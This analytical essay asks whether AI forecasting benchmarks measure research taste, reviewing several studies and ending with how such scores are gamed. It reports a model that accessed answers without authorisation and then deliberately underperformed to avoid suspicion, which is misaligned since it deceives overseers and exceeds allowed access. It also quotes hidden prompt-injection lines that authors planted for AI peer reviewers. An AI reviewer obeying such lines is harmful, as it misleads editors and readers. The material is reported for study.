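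In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tests newer models on a wider range of interventions. Many economists register a plan before they have results. Vivalt had AI models turn such plans into numerical questions without seeing the finished papers, and other checks matched the questions to the reported results. Of 14,103 questions, 1,459 from 36 papers were kept. The rest were dropped mostly because the papers did not report a result that clearly answered them.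 The forecasting models could read the plan but could not search the web.

Vivalt expressed effects in standard deviations of the outcome so that exam marks and incomes could be compared on the same scale. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers. On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is less than one point. But most of the true effects were also small, so a small error does not by itself show skill. The table compares average squared errors, with each paper weighted equally.

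| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39% lower than that of the better simple rule. Part of the remaining error is noise in the studies themselves. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract that noise, the model's error was 55% lower. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. These ranges contained it about as often as intended and were wider for effects that proved harder to predict. The 21 papers are too few to rank the newer models, and a few badly forecast papers account for much of the error.

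The comparison was with simple rules, so it does not show how the models compare with economists. Vivalt also concludes that if a model can predict a result this well, the study may have taught little, and economists should perhaps attempt more ambitious projects.

### Predicting which experiments come next

A researcher also has to decide which experiments would make an early finding convincing. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests whether AI models can do this, using four recent AI safety papers. The AI model Opus 4.8 divided each paper into separate claims and hid all but the main one. Other models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments, and Opus 4.8 judged whether each proposal matched one of the 36 hidden claims. A match required the same manipulation and a comparable measurement, but the predicted result did not matter,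 so the test does not measure forecasting.

The number of claims the models predicted depended more on the paper than on the model. Between them, the models found all eight hidden claims of a paper on teaching models a set of values before fine-tuning, but only two of seven in *Conditional Misalignment*. That paper's main finding is that a model trained partly on recipes for poisonous fish dishes can seem harmless until a prompt mentions fish or the sea. Its other experiments mostly concern inoculation prompting, a technique that tries to stop bad behaviour from spreading by asking for it openly during training. No model connected the main finding to inoculation prompting. Even after being shown one of those experiments, models proposed the closest remaining one in only about a quarter of attempts.

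Missing a hidden experiment is weak evidence of poor taste, because a good researcher might have taken the work in another direction. For example, the models suggested testing whether someone who knew nothing about the training data could discover the trigger. The post's author considered this a reasonable extension, but it scored nothing.

Allowing 64 proposals per paper also rewards quantity. With that many, GPT-5.5 found about 21 of the 36 claims and Fable 5 found about 16. With only four per paper, they found about 7 each, so GPT-5.5's lead came from its longer lists. A researcher with time for four experiments needs the best ones at the top of the list. The test had no human baseline.

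### When a model may already know the result

All these tests can fail through contamination, where the model recalls an answer from its training data instead of predicting it. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of foreign-policy advisers with GPT-4o and matched the direction of the human result in five of six comparisons. The human experiments had appeared in 2022, two years before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so its training data may have included them. Random guessing would also match at least five of six directions 11% of the time.

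Prior exposure can contaminate human forecasts too. Wen and colleagues discarded three of their experts' 225 predictions because the expert had already read about both ideas.

The most common safeguard is to use only results that appeared after the model's training data ended. Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to date from after June 2024, and stopped the search agent from retrieving anything later. Vivalt searched for the first public release of each result, since findings often circulate before the paper does, and allowed each model to forecast only papers from after its own cut-off. Mule and colleagues did not separate their main test set by date, so the models' original training could have included some of those leaderboards. GPT-5 scored 61%, so any such exposure did not make the task easy, but training on similar questions might help a model use results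 it had partly memorized.

Researchers rely on developers to report a model's training cut-off date, and a test built around one cut-off goes out of date as newer models are released. Pairs from late 2024 are a fair test of GPT-4.1 but not of models trained in 2026. Few studies are recent enough to test the newest models, so Vivalt's sample shrank from 36 papers to 21 for GPT-6 Astra.

Testing a model on unpublished results rules out recall more reliably. When Ashokkumar and colleagues looked only at studies that were not public by GPT-4's training cut-off, the correlations remained high, so recall cannot explain most of that model's success. Producing such results for a test takes a lot of work. The 35 unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues started with took about 3,600 hours to carry out.

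A recall test checks whether a model can report information about a study when prompted. In Vivalt's project, models recognised some results from papers that the date check had already excluded, and none from the papers that remained. This is reassuring, but a model might use information it cannot report, so Vivalt also checked how the results changed without the papers the models had forecast best. Removing one perfectly forecast paper out of 21 would raise the average error by only 5%, so a single leak could not have produced the result.

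Recall tests can also raise false alarms. In the safety study, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 appeared to recognise a paper called *Alignment Pretraining*, but a commenter pointed out that Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, two months before the paper. The post's author agreed that the test was poor and tried asking models to name each paper's authors from its title. Three models named four of *Conditional Misalignment*'s five authors, but they could have guessed the names, because those four had also written a well-known earlier paper on the same subject. The commenter suggested asking for details of the paper itself and comparing the answers with those of a model too old to have seen it.

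### Forecasting compared with doing

A forecaster gets one attempt at each question, while a researcher runs an experiment, learns from it and chooses the next one. TasteVal, the benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, tests models on all of the researcher's process except the coding, using eight AI research tasks such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks and have not released them, so models have no published solutions to recall. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

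They recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the subject beforehand. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = expert's processor hours / model's processor hours

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model took to reach it. If the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours and the expert used all 40, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes its 40 hours at a score the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

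Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.30, equivalent to doing an expert's 40 hours of work in about 17. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts on tasks like these, but its lead could be small. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks, across which a model's multipliers often differed by a factor of ten or more. The standard was strong because it compared the average of the model's attempts with the best expert on each task. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

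The multiplier exaggerates small differences in quality when progress is slow. If an expert's score barely rises in the last 20 hours, a model with a slightly better approach can pass the expert's final score in half the time. This may help explain why the best models' multipliers have doubled every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months.

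Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting on experiments from the same project. For each of 1,173 experiments, models read the description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt, then predicted the new score. Predicting no change from the previous score gave an average error of 0.61, measured relative to the usual change from one experiment to the next. The researchers reran some experiments with different random seeds and found that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models' errors were about halfway between these two figures.

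Models can therefore match or beat experts at reaching a good result even when their forecasts of individual experiments are far from perfect. A researcher who forecasts wrongly loses one experiment, and its result improves the next choice. Better forecasts should still help, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use compute to find it. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with conditions for stopping early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The model also read more widely, so any improvement may not have come from the predictions.

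Some research skills have little to do with predicting a score. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a lucky run for an improvement. Models also depended on clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. None of the 540 model submissions they classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component that was new to the literature.

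### Ideas before and after execution

A high rating for an untested idea is also a kind of forecast. The second of the two studies by Si and colleagues that Kanke recounts, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether such ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a person or an AI system. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

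Scores for the AI ideas fell further than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on several measures. Reviewers seem to have overrated something about the AI proposals in particular, perhaps ambitious plans whose weaknesses became obvious only when someone tried to carry them out. Inconsistent reviewing alone should have affected both groups about equally, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the human ideas went to better researchers.

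Running an experiment cannot make an idea less original, so the fall in novelty scores needs another explanation. Reviewers may have judged a proposal to be new from its description, then found that the working version was close to existing methods. The researchers may also have changed the ideas while carrying them out, in which case the two sets of scores refer to slightly different ideas. Execution adds the most information about effectiveness, because reviewers of a finished paper can see whether the method worked, while their excitement scores are still opinions.

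## Whether a good forecasting score shows good research taste

Reviewers who overrate an untested idea have made a bad forecast and, if they fund it, a bad choice. It is tempting to reason in the other direction, from good forecasts to good taste, but that takes four premises:

1. People with good taste forecast better than others.
2. Nothing simpler explains their success, such as knowing the base rate, reading the p-value or trusting famous authors.
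3. The questions that get an answer resemble those that do not, where people most need judgment.
4. The outcome is one that people have reason to value.

Even if good taste improves forecasts, a good score may be weak evidence of taste. Suppose one researcher in five has good taste, and 80% of them do well on a forecasting test. If 40% of the other researchers also do well, perhaps by following a simple rule, only a third of the high scorers have good taste. If only 10% of the others do well, two-thirds of the high scorers do.

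### Forecasting a result and choosing a project

In 1887 the physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the earth's motion through the aether. Michelson expected to detect it, but they found almost no sign of it. His forecast was wrong, but the experiment was an excellent choice because the result helped discredit the aether and led to new physics.

A forecast leaves out how much a result would matter. A safe project might have a 90% chance of a result worth 1 unit, and a risky one a 10% chance of a result worth 20. The risky project is worth more on average, 2 units compared with 0.9. Two researchers who both give the risky project a 10% chance get the same Brier score for that forecast, even if one takes it on and the other turns it down.

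In Kanke's study of AI agents, many failed experiments were still worth running. When a sound experiment missed the threshold its agent had set, AI reviewers still found the evidence informative half the time, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis. When an experiment passed, they found the evidence inconclusive 20% of the time. Four agents tested the same idea, that a language model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewers thought all four results supported it, but only three experiments passed, because three agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and the fourth had set it at 8. A forecaster who gave each experiment a 90% chance of passing would have lost 0.01 on each of the three that passed and 0.81 on the fourth, even though the forecaster was right about the science each time.

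The agents also tended to prefer experiments that were likely to pass. Experiments they ranked first passed 47% of the time, while those they ranked last passed 29% of the time. When other models ranked the same proposals, their favourites were original experiments less often than a random pick would have been.

The counterargument is that choosing projects well still requires forecasts. Nobody can compare the safe project with the risky one without a rough idea of their chances of success, here 90% and 10%. On this view, forecasting is one part of taste, so people with good taste should forecast better on average, with exceptions like Michelson.

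Kanke's data allow a rough check, because the same six models proposed experiments and forecast the results of all the proposals. In the table, an experiment counts as original if it goes beyond the paper the agents started from and reviewers thought few researchers would have listed it.

| Model | Brier score on all experiments | Sound, valuable and new, out of five | Original experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
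| GPT-6 Astra | 0.179 | 2.9 | 42 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.181 | 3.2 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.182 | 3.4 | 42 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.192 | 2.6 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.205 | 0.6 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.216 | 1.4 | 13 |

The four larger models forecast better than the two smaller ones and also proposed more worthwhile experiments. This is weak evidence of a specific link between forecasting and choosing experiments, because larger models do most things better. The top three forecast almost equally well, yet Astra and Sol each proposed about four times as many original experiments as Opus 5.5. AI models supplied all the ratings, and human researchers might have rated the experiments differently.

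### What a simple rule can achieve

The p-value rule did almost as well as the traders in the early markets. But a researcher who knew only that rule would have no basis for choosing what to study, because an experiment that nobody has run has no p-value.

Taste is probably, to some extent, a collection of such rules, which researchers learn from experience and apply without thinking. Someone who has worked out unaided why a p-value of 0.04 is a warning has learned something about research. But taste differs from applying a rule when the rule gives the wrong answer. For example, a finding may have a p-value of 0.001 only because the treated group got easier questions, which a person can notice by reading the methods but not by looking only at the p-value.

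Organisers can build a test around that difference. If all the findings come from one field and have about the same p-value, a rule based on field and p-value gives them all the same forecast and has an AUC of 0.5. A judge who does better must be using something else. Removing the names of authors and journals deals with prestige in the same way, at least where the judge does not recognise the study. When organisers cannot match the findings, they can measure how far a judge improves on the rule:

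skill = 1 − (judge's Brier score / rule's Brier score)

Someone who copies the rule gets a skill of zero. This adjustment can make a large difference even when the rule is only the base rate. In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of its own experiments had a Brier score of 0.120 and Fable 5.1's had 0.222, but much of that gap came from their different base rates. Astra's experiments passed only 20% of the time, so always answering 20% would have scored 0.16. Fable 5.1's passed 55% of the time, so always answering 55% would have scored about 0.25. Astra's skill was therefore about 25% and Fable 5.1's about 10%. GPT-6 Luna's was about −22%, because its forecasts scored worse than always answering its own base rate.

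Even after this correction, a good score may reflect how much information the question contains. Kanke's agents had read the paper and its code and searched the literature before forecasting. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and a description of each experiment, forecast about as well. Their Brier scores differed by 0.006, with a margin of error of 0.015. The agents' extra research thus added little or nothing to their forecasts, although Kanke notes that the design may be partly responsible. Each description had to be complete enough for a separate agent to carry out the experiment, so the proposer had few private insights left to use.

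### Questions that take twenty years

Predicting whether a young field will still matter in twenty years takes exactly the judgment that a test of research taste should measure, but nobody can score a student's prediction until the student is well into a career.

Forecasting studies use questions that resolve in months or a few years, and evidence suggests that checkable questions differ from the rest. Besides replications, SCORE ran reproductions, in which researchers repeat the original analysis on the original data. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When the original team had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% when the reproducers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. The rebuilding may have caused some of those failures, but a forecaster who learned from the papers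 with shared data would greatly overestimate how often the others reproduce.

One way to avoid the wait is to ask about milestones, such as whether a prototype will work within two years or whether a second laboratory will adopt a method within four. This helps only if the milestones track the final outcome. Suppose a judge's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with early success, and early success has a correlation of 0.5 with lasting importance. If the judge knows nothing about lasting importance beyond what early success reveals, the correlation between the forecasts and lasting importance would be only 0.25. A judge with real foresight would do better, but scores on the early questions cannot identify that judge. Someone who correctly expects a slow start followed by a breakthrough would look worse for the first ten years than someone who follows fashion.

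Another way is to use old questions whose answers are now known. People would recognise the answers, but an AI model trained only on text from before 2006 could be asked about the prospects of fields as they stood then. Such a model would have much less to learn from than current models, so its failures would be weak evidence that current models would fail too.

### Does skill on measurable research carry over?

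There is a similar gap between research that has a score and research that does not. Skill may carry over from one to the other because much of the work is the same. Noticing a confounded comparison, or distrusting a difference no larger than the noise, helps a researcher whether or not a benchmark measures the result. Carlsmith's view that much alignment research resembles normal science also supports this.

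This assumption can greatly affect forecasts of AI progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how fast models' experimental taste is improving into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the probability that better taste alone could sustain ever faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that taste in frontier AI research improves as fast, relative to general capability, as it does on their eight tasks. They did not test how well models choose problems, and they regard the results as upper bounds if that skill is improving more slowly.

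The argument against treating a good score as evidence of research taste is that a score defines progress for the researcher and lets trial and error replace judgment. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that people's judgment of fuzzy research is systematically flawed, it would also be hard to tell whether an AI system's skill had carried over to such research.

One of the researchers behind TASTE expects developers to build benchmarks for easily checked research and models to get much better at it, but is uncertain how far that will improve their taste elsewhere. The same researcher doubts that training on one hard-to-check benchmark helps much with others, because models would probably be much stronger by now if it did. That argument is suggestive at best, since developers may not have had much to train on. Good benchmarks of this kind are rare and small (TASTE has 92 pairs).

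The most direct evidence comes from a trial in which Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method. This roughly halved Opus 5.0's efficiency and cut the older Opus 4.5's to 40% of what it had been, though both margins of error were wide enough to include no loss. In almost every run, both models made their own test to replace the missing one. Opus 5.0 often built its test from public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its own training data, and its results there were often a poor guide to the real score. So the newer model seems to have been better at deciding what to measure, which is a large part of research without a benchmark. The human experts in the comparison had been able to see the score, so the models might have compared better under equal conditions. But the models still had the information that a correct score existed, whereas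 in much conceptual research nobody knows whether there is anything to measure.

Evidence from training models is mixed on whether forecasting skill transfers. Learning to predict citations also made Scientific Judge better at predicting review scores, but models trained to sort management papers by journal tier did only modestly better than guessing in other fields. Both results concern transfer between measurable outcomes, which is presumably easier than transfer to research taste.

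### What a replication leaves out

A forecaster can score well by predicting results that are not worth studying. For example, a study showing that people take longer to read a long paragraph than a short one would replicate every time, and a forecaster who gave it a 99% chance would lose only 0.0001, but no sensible funder would pay for it. Organisers can remove this easy credit by dropping the claims on which all forecasters agree, but the remaining claims, though harder to predict, are not necessarily more important.

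An important claim can replicate and still be wrong. If a questionnaire meant to measure happiness actually measures politeness, it may give the same misleading result in every laboratory. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* lists validated methods among the things credibility requires beyond repeatable results, along with managing competing interests and matching the strength of a claim to the evidence.

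SCORE measured credibility in three ways, which made it possible to check how well one measure could stand in for another. It used replications, reproductions and robustness tests, in which at least five analysts each reanalysed a paper's data in their own way. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) reports correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the three measures. If half of all claims pass each of two tests and the correlation between the tests is 0.30, a claim that passes one has a 65% chance of passing the other. At −0.04 the chance is 48%, close to the 50% expected if the tests were unrelated.

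The ranking of fields depended on the measure too. Education had the highest estimated replication rate (63%) but the lowest reproduction rate (25%), while economics had the lowest estimated replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%). The margins of error are wide enough that the two fields may not differ in replication rate. Correlations with other possible signs of credibility were weaker still, with a typical size of 0.08.

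Abatayo and colleagues think the correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably wrong, because claims that had already reproduced were more likely to get a robustness test. Noise also weakens correlations. In SCORE's replications, even two criteria applied to the same results had a median correlation of only 0.51, so a correlation of 0.30 between different kinds of test seems less low. The underlying qualities may be more closely related than the measures, though noise alone would not turn a strong positive relation into a negative one.

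A forecast of replication predicts only whether a finding will replicate. A policymaker who relied on that forecast alone could still trust a finding that disappears under a different, equally reasonable analysis. Human and machine forecasts of replication had a median correlation of 0.23 with the actual results, and they could easily be less informative about anything less closely related to replication. Brian Nosek told the University of Virginia that no single number can show people whether to trust a finding.

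Abatayo and colleagues correlated properties of claims, not the skills of judges, so their findings do not show that forecasting ability is just as fragmented. A meteorologist can be good at predicting both temperature and wind even if warm days are no windier than cold ones. To learn whether people who are good at one kind of research forecast are also good at another, researchers would need to give the same judges several kinds.

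### Do the proxies agree about the same judges?

The table puts three leading results next to each other.

| | Designing experiments (TasteVal) | Predicting citations (Scientific Judge's test) | Predicting experts' preferences (TASTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.4, without special training | Fable 5 |
| Result | 2.30 times as efficient as the expert | 82% | 60% |
| Guessing | – | 25% | 50% |
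| People | Best expert on each task, set at 1 | – | 77% |
| What the judge works with | Results of its own experiments | Titles and abstracts | Proposals of 200 to 250 words |
| Closeness of the options | – | At least twofold in citations | At least two points out of five |

Differences between the tests could account for much of the apparent pattern, in which models design experiments better than people, predict the community's response well, and predict experts' preferences poorly. Each column has a different model. A citation answer had to be right in both orders, so ordinary accuracy on that test is at least 82% and the true gap from TASTE is at least as large as it looks. But the citation test may also be easier, because each pair has one clear winner and an abstract can reveal how the work turned out. The human standards also differ. TasteVal's experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading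 before they began, and only the best attempt on each task counted. The researchers in TASTE spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

Comparing the same model across tests is safer, but few models appear in more than one. Opus 5.5 was ahead of Fable 5.1 in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, with a multiplier of 2.25 against 1.68 on the seven tasks both attempted. It was also ahead in Kanke's study, both in forecasting and in the share of its proposed experiments that were worthwhile. However, the margins of error of the two multipliers overlap almost completely, and if each of the three comparisons were a coin toss, the same model would come out ahead in all of them a quarter of the time.

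Opus 5 fits the pattern less well. It roughly matched the experts on the four TasteVal tasks used for the hidden-score trial, with a multiplier of 1.12, but scored 51% on TASTE. That could mean that designing experiments and recognising good proposals are separate abilities. The TASTE result could equally be due to the prompt's wording, since the same model scored 62% when Baig and colleagues asked for its own preference instead of a prediction.

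Studies that test the choice of question separately from the choice of method differ on which of the two models do worse. Hall and Myers found that recent models designed better studies than an eminent political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong and colleagues found that models came closer to human researchers in the problems they chose than in their approaches. These results are compatible because Hall and Myers judged whether a model's questions were better than a famous scholar's, while Zhong and colleagues measured whether other researchers had chosen similar ones. A model could do well on the second measure by proposing questions that many researchers are already asking.

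Combining such abilities into one number hides these differences. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests 14 models on 502 two-way choices, and its headline score is the plain average of each model's accuracies on research and engineering questions. A model with 70% on engineering and 50% on research gets the same score as one with 60% on both, although the second is the better judge of research.

There is even less evidence about people. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that some forecasters did consistently well across social science studies, so there is probably a stable skill at predicting treatment effects. It is unknown whether the same people would be good at predicting replication results or choosing projects of their own.

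### A screen for one ability

The best defence of these proxies is that a test can be useful for one purpose without measuring all of taste. A licensing office has good reason to use an eye test, even though the test doesn't show who drives well.

In an interview with Brown (2026), *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust in Science*, Nosek describes replicability as one part of credibility and a practical place to start. Forecasts of replicability could help direct attention and money. Nosek also observes that the usual alternatives, such as asking whether a journal has reviewed and published the finding, are crude. A proxy can be incomplete and still be worth using, as long as it is better than these.

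In the second round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge, 130 claims had results and 55% replicated. A funder who rechecked 26 of them at random would expect to find about 12 failures. Of the 26 claims that the models rated least likely to replicate, only 33% did, so a funder who rechecked those would find about 17. That is five more failures for the same money, whether the models have taste or have merely learned which fields and p-values are associated with failed replications.

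Choosing people is riskier, because anyone the test misjudges bears the consequences. In the applicant test run by MATS, 50 of 393 people fell below expectations. Rejecting all of them would have removed 13% of the pool but only 6 of the 103 applicants whom mentors later ranked. That is a reasonable way to shorten a list if the programme wants to predict mentors' rankings. A programme looking for the next Michelson would have to ask whether the mentors or the test had misjudged those 6.

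The defence fails once someone treats the screen as the full test. It is fair to say that a person with a good replication score is good at spotting findings that won't replicate, but calling this good research taste assumes the four premises again.

### A study that could settle it

None of the studies so far has followed the same judges from their forecasts to the outcomes of the projects they chose. MATS (2026) shows why those outcomes are needed. Over three cohorts, a commercial coding test predicted fairly well who got into the fellowship, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of fellows' work. An analysis that stopped at admission would have made the test look successful. One reason for the weak correlation may be that admission had already removed most people with low scores, which makes any remaining relation hard to see.

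A proper study would begin by giving the same researchers and AI models several proxy tests of taste: forecasting unpublished replications with matched p-values, predicting the results of planned experiments, comparing anonymous proposals, and predicting how the field will receive new papers. The organisers would also score simple rules on the same questions. They could then test whether one underlying ability explains most of the results or several are needed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, applies a suitable method to eight safety benchmarks. The method estimates hidden traits from the pattern of answers, allowing for some questions being harder or more revealing than others. The study would need to test general ability separately, because otherwise clever judges who do well at everything would make taste look like a single ability.

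Next, every judge would receive a budget and choose which projects to support. Kanke proposes a similar test for AI agents, which would divide a fixed budget among their own experiments and revise the division after the first results. Human researchers would receive the same budget for comparison. To separate taste from technical skill, the organisers should randomly assign the projects to other people to carry out, as Si and colleagues did with ideas. The organisers should also run a random sample of the projects that judges rejected, since this is the only way to learn whether a judge turned down something better. Weighting each sampled project by the inverse of its chance of selection would keep the comparison fair.

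Judging the outcomes is the hardest part. One panel could rate whether each result was sound, another whether it was surprising, and a third whether anyone else had used it. The panels would not know who chose what, and would rate the results after one, five and twenty years. Using separate panels matters because raters tend to form one general impression. In the MATS data, mentors rated four different qualities, but a single factor for overall quality accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in their ratings.

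The study would need about 85 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between forecasting scores and the success of chosen projects. If half of the variation in measured success were noise, the observable correlation would fall to about 0.21, and the study would need roughly 170 judges. Jaffe and Sherburn spent $9,123 on each expert attempt, so at that rate one attempt by each of 170 people would cost about $1.6 million. A version with AI agents and small experiments would cost far less, since a set of five small experiments in Kanke's study cost about $15, including the proposals, but there are not 170 independent AI models to test.

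A smaller study is already possible at MATS, which gave its taste test to applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. When MATS analysed the selection that May, it had no ratings of the fellows' work. Comparing their test scores with later ratings would be a first check on whether the test predicts good research and not just admission. With only about 120 fellows, most of whom scored well, the comparison could detect a relation only if it were fairly strong.

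## How the scores could be gamed, and what limits the gaming

A fellowship that chose its fellows by a taste test would give applicants a reason to raise their scores in ways that don't improve their taste. Forecasting scores can fail to measure taste even when everyone is honest, and gaming makes them less accurate. Forecasters, the researchers whose work they judge, and the people who settle the outcomes can all game the scores.

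### Gaming by forecasters

The mildest form of gaming is to rely on surface cues. On Trehan and Chopra's test, always picking the more similar text would have beaten every AI model. A forecaster who uses such a shortcut stays within the contest's rules, but the score no longer measures judgment.

A forecaster can also game the scores by looking up the answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

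A trader can also bet to move the market price rather than to make a profit. An author might want a high price on their own paper, and a rival might want a low one. Economists have long disagreed about whether such manipulation works.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) give an optimistic view of manipulation in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. In their model, a manipulator wants the price to be near some target, and the other traders are unsure what the target is. On average the target has no effect on the price, because the other traders adjust for the manipulation they expect. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate, since it raises the profits of well-informed traders.

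Under the logarithmic scoring rule, those profits come from the manipulator's losses. Suppose a finding has an even chance of replicating and a manipulator pushes its price from 0.5 to 0.7. The manipulator expects to lose 0.087b, or about 9 points if b is 100, and whoever pushes the price back expects to gain the same amount. This in effect rewards other people for studying the claim. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls such prices "especially incorruptible". He expects a real-money market that almost anyone can join to become more accurate as the number of wealthy parties known to want to manipulate it grows.

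Early laboratory experiments supported this view. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes one by Hanson and colleagues in which some traders earned extra money when the price was high. The other traders knew the direction of the bias and adjusted for it.

Deck and colleagues then designed an experiment to favour the manipulator. Eight traders each received a private hint, correct two times in three, about whether a share would pay 100 or nothing. Observers who saw only the trading had to divide their money between the two outcomes. Most rounds also included a manipulator who had plenty of cash, knew the true outcome and earned money only when the observers invested wrongly. These manipulators destroyed much of the information in the prices and misled the observers. Unaccepted offers to buy and sell remained informative, so a careful observer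 could have done better by looking at them. Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each version, but their manipulator resembles a scientist whose grant depends on a price and who doesn't mind losing a few points to raise it.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, by placing random bets in 817 live markets on Manifold, where people bet mainly with play money. They pushed some prices up by 5 percentage points and others down by 5, and left a third group alone. The 10-point gap between the first two groups shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after two months. More than half of the distortion remained after two months, perhaps because later traders took the altered price as evidence. In markets with many traders, a third of the distortion disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in markets with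 few, although that difference could be due to chance.

Replication markets resemble Manifold more than Hanson's ideal. Participants in Replication Markets had small allowances, which limited both how far a manipulator could push a price and how much others could spend correcting it. Nobody would have time to correct a bet placed in the last minute. The project averaged prices over the second half of trading, which would reduce the effect of such a bet but not of an early one that nobody noticed.

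Traders can profit by spotting and reversing suspicious bets. According to Twardy's blog, ctwardy, one participant in an earlier science market made much of their profit with a program that reversed half of any wild trade by a new account. The program's first version lost thousands of points to a savvy opponent, which suggests automatic corrections can be gamed too.

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found in an experiment that managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present, and that suspicion of manipulation alone led to worse decisions. A funder who suspects manipulation in a replication market may therefore ignore accurate prices, even if nobody has tried to manipulate them.

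### Gaming by the researchers being judged

Researchers can game the scores by changing what they study or how they describe it. If they were rewarded only for replicability, the easiest response would be to study things that are almost certain to replicate. There is no well-documented case of researchers doing this to please forecasters, probably because few careers depend on such forecasts yet. If researchers were rewarded for high citation forecasts, they would have a reason to join whichever topic was already growing fastest.

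Changing the description is easier, and researchers have been documented doing it to influence AI reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 preprints that contained instructions invisible to an ordinary reader. Some demanded a positive review, while others gave the AI a detailed framework for its evaluation. The instructions consistently favored the authors, which casts doubt on the excuse that they were a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. A trap could instead have told the AI to include an unusual word in its review.

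Papers continued to carry hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates errors and misconduct in research, searched a preprint's file for the word "Ignore" and found an instruction for any AI reader to write "a balanced but ultimately good review". It was in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The journal version did not contain the instruction, but another paper was published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* with a hidden prompt. The publisher retracted that paper because phrases such as "immediately write a positive review" breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

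Wording changed to raise a paper's score is harder to detect than hidden instructions, which are easy to find once someone looks. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, leaving about 96% of each paper's text unchanged. In each of five rounds, a language model wrote four versions of the abstract, an AI reviewer scored each version six times, and the highest-scoring version became the starting point for the next round. This took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

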